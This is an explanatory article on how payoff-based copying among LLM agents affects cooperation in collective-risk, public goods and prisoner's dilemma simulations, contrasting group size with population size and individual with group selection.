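In the collective-risk game, group members share the same pool and risk, so their payoffs differ only because of what they contributed. Huynh and colleagues prove that a member that contributes *d* units less than another earns *d* more if the group reaches the threshold, and (1 − *p*) × *d* more on average if it doesn't, where *p* is the risk of losing everything. The lowest contributor therefore always earns at least as much as everyone else in its group, even if its low contribution made the group fail.

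Comparison across groups can reverse this advantage. Suppose two groups play the five-player game, with four contributors in one and one in the other.

| Group | Contributors | Each contributor earns | Each free-rider earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 of 5 | 6 | 10 |
| Second | 1 of 5 | −4 | 0 |
| Average over both | 5 of 10 | 4 | 2 |

Free-riders earn 4 more than contributors within each group, but contributors earn 2 more on average across both groups, because most of them are in the group that succeeded. If agents compare themselves only with members of their own group, copying favours free-riding. If they compare themselves with agents in both groups, the contributor has the higher payoff in 16 of the 25 pairings of a contributor with a free-rider.

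This reversal depends on most of the contributors being in the same group. If a large population forms its groups at random, contributors and free-riders have the same partners on average. Contributors then earn more only if

*B* × P(pivotal) > *c*,

which is also the condition for a self-interested player to contribute. Copying can therefore lead a population to free-ride even if nobody in it works out that free-riding pays. Repeated games are more complicated, because a contribution in one round may encourage others to contribute later.

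### Copying among 512 users

Willis and colleagues simulated 512 users, each with one of three models and either selfish or collective instructions. In each generation, users played in random groups until everyone had played at least four games. Each user then compared payoffs with one other user and could copy that user's model and instructions. Users couldn't see each other's strategies, so a user who switched received one of the strategies the new model had already written under the new instructions. Each user's model and instructions also had a 0.25% chance of changing at random.

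They ran this for 2,000 generations, 100 times with groups of four and 100 times with groups of 64, and averaged the results over the last 100 generations. If payoffs had no influence, about half of the users would have had collective instructions. In the threshold game, the share was only 18% with groups of four and 9% with groups of 64. Welfare efficiency, their rescaled measure of welfare, was 57% with groups of four and 23% with groups of 64.

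Groups score about 23% even if nobody contributes, so that score is not evidence of cooperation. In each round, a player who does not contribute keeps 1 unit, and everyone receives 2 units if at least half of the group contributes.

| Group's total payoff per round | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Best case: exactly half contribute | 10 | 160 |
| Worst case: one contributor short of half | 3 | 33 |
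| Nobody contributes | 4 | 64 |
| Welfare efficiency if nobody contributes | (4 − 3) / (10 − 3) = 14% | (64 − 33) / (160 − 33) = 24% |
| Welfare efficiency after copying | 57% | 23% |

Members of groups of 64 earned an average of about 0.97 units per round, slightly less than the 1 unit they would have earned if everyone had always kept their money. In the best case, they would have earned 2.5. Members of groups of four earned about 1.75, which is possible only if their groups reached the threshold in at least about half the rounds.

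Willis and colleagues report that groups of 64 with mostly selfish strategies never reached the threshold. If so, a score of 23% means that about two members contributed in an average round, although about six had collective instructions. Most of those six must have been holding back too, which is sensible when two contributions are too few to reach the threshold.

Contributors also earn closer to what free-riders earn in a small group. If every other member contributes 20% of the time, a contribution is pivotal 38% of the time in a group of four and almost never in a group of 64. A contributor then earns about 0.23 units less per round than a free-rider in the group of four, and a full unit less in the group of 64. Copying works against contributors in both groups, but much more weakly in the group of four.

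GPT-5.4 Mini with selfish instructions became the most common setup, with 38% of users in groups of four and 80% in groups of 64. Willis and colleagues attribute its success to contributing less often than the other selfish strategies. But when they tested every possible history, it contributed slightly more often than the other two models with selfish instructions. This may be because many of those histories rarely occur in play.

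They also repeated the simulation with weaker and stronger copying.

| Strength of copying (β) | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare efficiency | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 26% | 67% | 24% | 26% |
| 1 | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| 4 | 24% | 56% | 3% | 24% |

With weak copying, collective instructions were much more common in groups of 64, but this barely raised welfare because large groups need about 40% to 50% collective strategies to do well. In groups of four, collective instructions were more common with the strongest copying than with the middle setting. This suggests that some collective strategies earn enough in small groups to compete with selfish ones. Having each user play 16 games per generation instead of four made almost no difference.

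Collective instructions survived better in the linear game, where 40% of users in groups of four kept them. Willis and colleagues think this is because some small groups consist entirely of collective strategies and do much better than the rest. If half of all users have collective instructions, one in 16 groups of four is entirely collective, compared with one in about 18 quintillion groups of 64.

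How the strategies react to other players' contributions probably matters as well. In the linear game, many collective strategies stop contributing when too few others contribute, so a free-rider who joins them may lose the benefit. Most collective strategies in the threshold game don't react this way.

### One group or several

Huynh and colleagues studied copying among the five models from their collective-risk experiments, using the payoffs each had earned in self-play and in mixed groups. They assumed that new models arrive so rarely that each one either takes over the whole population or disappears before the next arrives. They then calculated what share of the time each model would dominate in the long run.

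When the population was a single group of six, the calculation favoured Qwen3-235B, the model that contributed least relative to its partners. At a 90% risk, a population that copied the highest earners would reach the threshold in 47% of games. Without selection, if one of the five models were picked at random and used for all six players, it would do so in 76%.

With 30 agents, still playing in random groups of six, the calculation favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the fair-share model, at risks of 50% and 90%. The result changed once the population reached seven or eight agents.

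An example shows why so few extra agents are enough. Suppose one Qwen agent joins a population of Gemini agents at a 90% risk. The Qwen agent contributes 18 units and the five Gemini agents in its group contribute 20 each, so the group falls short of the threshold with 118. On average, the Qwen agent keeps 2.2 units and the Gemini agents in its group keep 2.0, while Gemini agents in a group without Qwen keep 20.

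| Agents in the population | Qwen agent's average payoff | Average payoff of the Gemini agents |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| 7 | 2.2 | 5.0 |
| 30 | 2.2 | 16.9 |

In a population of six, every Gemini agent suffers from the failure, so Qwen looks slightly better. With seven agents, each Gemini agent has a one in six chance of playing in a group without Qwen, which is enough to put Gemini ahead. This assumes that groups with one Qwen agent and five Gemini agents always fail. In the experiments, they failed in 19 of 30 games, but Gemini would still come out ahead with seven agents.

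Gemini agents can take over a group of Qwen agents more easily than the reverse. A single Gemini agent among Qwen agents contributes 20 towards a threshold the group misses anyway, but earns only 0.2 units less than the others, a disadvantage small enough for chance to overcome. A single Qwen agent among 29 Gemini agents earns nearly 15 units less than they do, so others will almost never copy it.

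By this calculation, Qwen does better than Gemini in both populations at a 10% risk. Failure now lowers the payoff of each Gemini agent in Qwen's group by only 2 units on average. A lone Qwen agent in a population of 30 earns 19.8, compared with about 19.7 for the average Gemini agent. Everyone would earn 36 in a group where nobody contributed. However, none of the five models plays that way at a 10% risk under the standard prompt, and copying can only spread behaviour that some agent already has.

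Gemini's advantage also suggests that the extra contributions that protect a group from a missed contribution can help agents that contribute less to spread. Groups of five Claude agents and one Qwen agent always reached the threshold, because the Claude agents contributed a little extra. The Qwen agent contributes about 18 units and keeps 22, while Claude agents keep about 19 whether or not Qwen is in their group. A Qwen agent that joined a population of Claude agents would therefore earn more than any of them, and others would copy it until groups containing Qwen began to miss the threshold.

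These results depend on which models are available. Huynh and colleagues found that the winners stayed the same with stronger copying and larger populations, but could change when copying was weak or when one of the models was removed. They used only payoffs from the standard prompt.

### Group size is not population size

Willis and colleagues changed the number of agents who play together and kept the population at 512, while Huynh and colleagues kept groups at six and changed the number of agents who could copy one another. So although larger numbers seem to hurt cooperation in one study and help it in the other, the two studies did not test the same change.

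In a larger group, each contribution is less likely to be pivotal, so a free-rider loses less by holding back. Agents in a larger population can compare themselves with more agents outside their own group, so one that makes its own group fail falls behind the members of successful groups. Even with groups of 64, 448 of the 512 agents are outside any given group. The collapse at that group size therefore happens mostly because contributions are almost never pivotal, and has little to do with agents beating their own partners.

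Researchers use "group size" for both terms, which makes them easy to confuse. In the word-choosing experiments of Flint and colleagues, for example, agents met in pairs, and nobody told them they belonged to a group, according to a summary by NERDS (2026), a research group at the IT University of Copenhagen. What Flint and colleagues call "group size" is therefore a population size as the term is used here.

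The distinction may also help explain another apparent conflict. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) simulated copying among 12 agents who played the repeated prisoner's dilemma in pairs. In each round of this game, a player earns more by defecting, but both players do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. The agents used aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies that models had written as code. With equal numbers of each type at the start and no random errors, cooperative strategies were the most likely to take over for ten of the twelve combinations of model and prompt. Neutral strategies narrowly beat them in the other two.

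Cooperation often recovered even when eight of the 12 agents were aggressive. By chance alone, aggressive strategies would take over the group 67% of the time. When GPT-5.4 Mini wrote the strategies from a direct prompt, aggressive ones took over only 22% of the time.

Zúñiga Bolívar leaves open whether the copying process or the population size explains why the result differs from the collapse among 512 users. Group size is at least as plausible. In a pair, each player knows who defected and can respond. GPT's aggressive strategies earned only 1.08 points per round against its cooperative strategies, which earned 3 with each other. In an anonymous group of 64, players cannot withhold the benefit from a single free-rider.

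Accidental moves weakened this protection. When the program reversed 10% of moves and eight of the 12 agents started out aggressive, aggressive strategies took over the group 52% to 77% of the time, close to the rate expected by chance.

*Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies* evolved prompts over 100 generations among 50 networked agents running on the older GPT-4o, again in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation survived in every network, but its stability depended heavily on how the agents were connected.

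### Copying whole groups

A company could copy its most successful teams instead of individual agents. In the two-group example, the first group earns a total of 34 and the second loses 4. If the company replaces the second group with a copy of the first, the number of contributors rises from five to eight out of ten. Replacing agents with copies of the top earners in their own group would have removed contributors from both groups.

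Huynh and colleagues report that *Group Selection Promotes Prosocial Prompts in Populations of LLM Agents* (Celiktemel, Eichhorn and colleagues, 2026) found that prompts collapsed into defection when they evolved under selection of individuals, but stayed prosocial under selection of groups.

The most successful group in a threshold game isn't necessarily the most generous one. In the five-player game, a group earns 38 with three contributors, 34 with four and 30 with five, so the best group to copy includes two free-riders. To preserve its success, the company would have to copy the whole team, including its mix of roles. If every agent got the same member's prompt, the new team would have five contributors or none, depending on whether that member contributed.

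Language models may prefer to take group success into account when choosing whom to imitate. *When groups attract* (2026) asked models from six families to choose between rules for imitating others in a public goods game. They preferred a rule that considers both individual and group success to rules that consider only one, whether the prompt cast them as contributors or non-contributors. But as in the collective-risk experiments, the models' stated preferences may not match their behaviour.

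### Do users really choose assistants this way?

When people choose an assistant, they may care more about price, how well it writes code, or which one they already use than about payoffs from a public goods game, which they don't usually compare. Willis and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation leaves out brand loyalty and the cost of switching, and present it as a guide to risks rather than a forecast.

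In the simulation, these other considerations would amount to a lower β, and whether they would prevent the collapse depends on how low it gets. Even a small influence of payoffs can be enough to cause the collapse, since groups of 64 still scored only 26% at a β of 0.25. At zero, payoffs would have no influence, and about half of users would have collective instructions on average, which is roughly what large groups need.

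The speed of copying also matters. Suppose half of a large population always contributes and the other half never does, in groups so large that no contribution is pivotal. With β = 1 on the rescaled payoffs, the share of contributors would fall from 50% to 9% in about 14 generations, and with β = 0.25 in about 56. If users reconsidered their choice once a month, the fall would take a little over a year with β = 1 and nearly five years with β = 0.25, by which time developers would probably have replaced all the models.

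New strategies can also spread for reasons unrelated to their success. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) discusses an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which the more successful half of the agents survived each generation and advised newcomers, who then wrote their own strategies. The agents played a game about giving to others, with no threshold. Over ten generations, cooperation rose among agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell among those running on GPT-4o. Both models are now old.

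A trend toward cooperation doesn't prove that cooperative strategies earned more, because a model that rewrites a strategy may make it slightly more cooperative each time, whatever it earned. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* therefore adds a control without selection to its experiment. The 512-user simulation avoids this bias because its random changes are equally likely to introduce either kind of instruction.

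The simulations are more realistic for a company that automatically copies its highest-scoring agents, because payoffs then determine what spreads. The company also chooses how agents are scored. If it runs one team and scores agents by what they keep, it will copy whichever agent contributes least. Scoring them by the team's total gives every teammate the same score, so the company has to run several teams and compare them.
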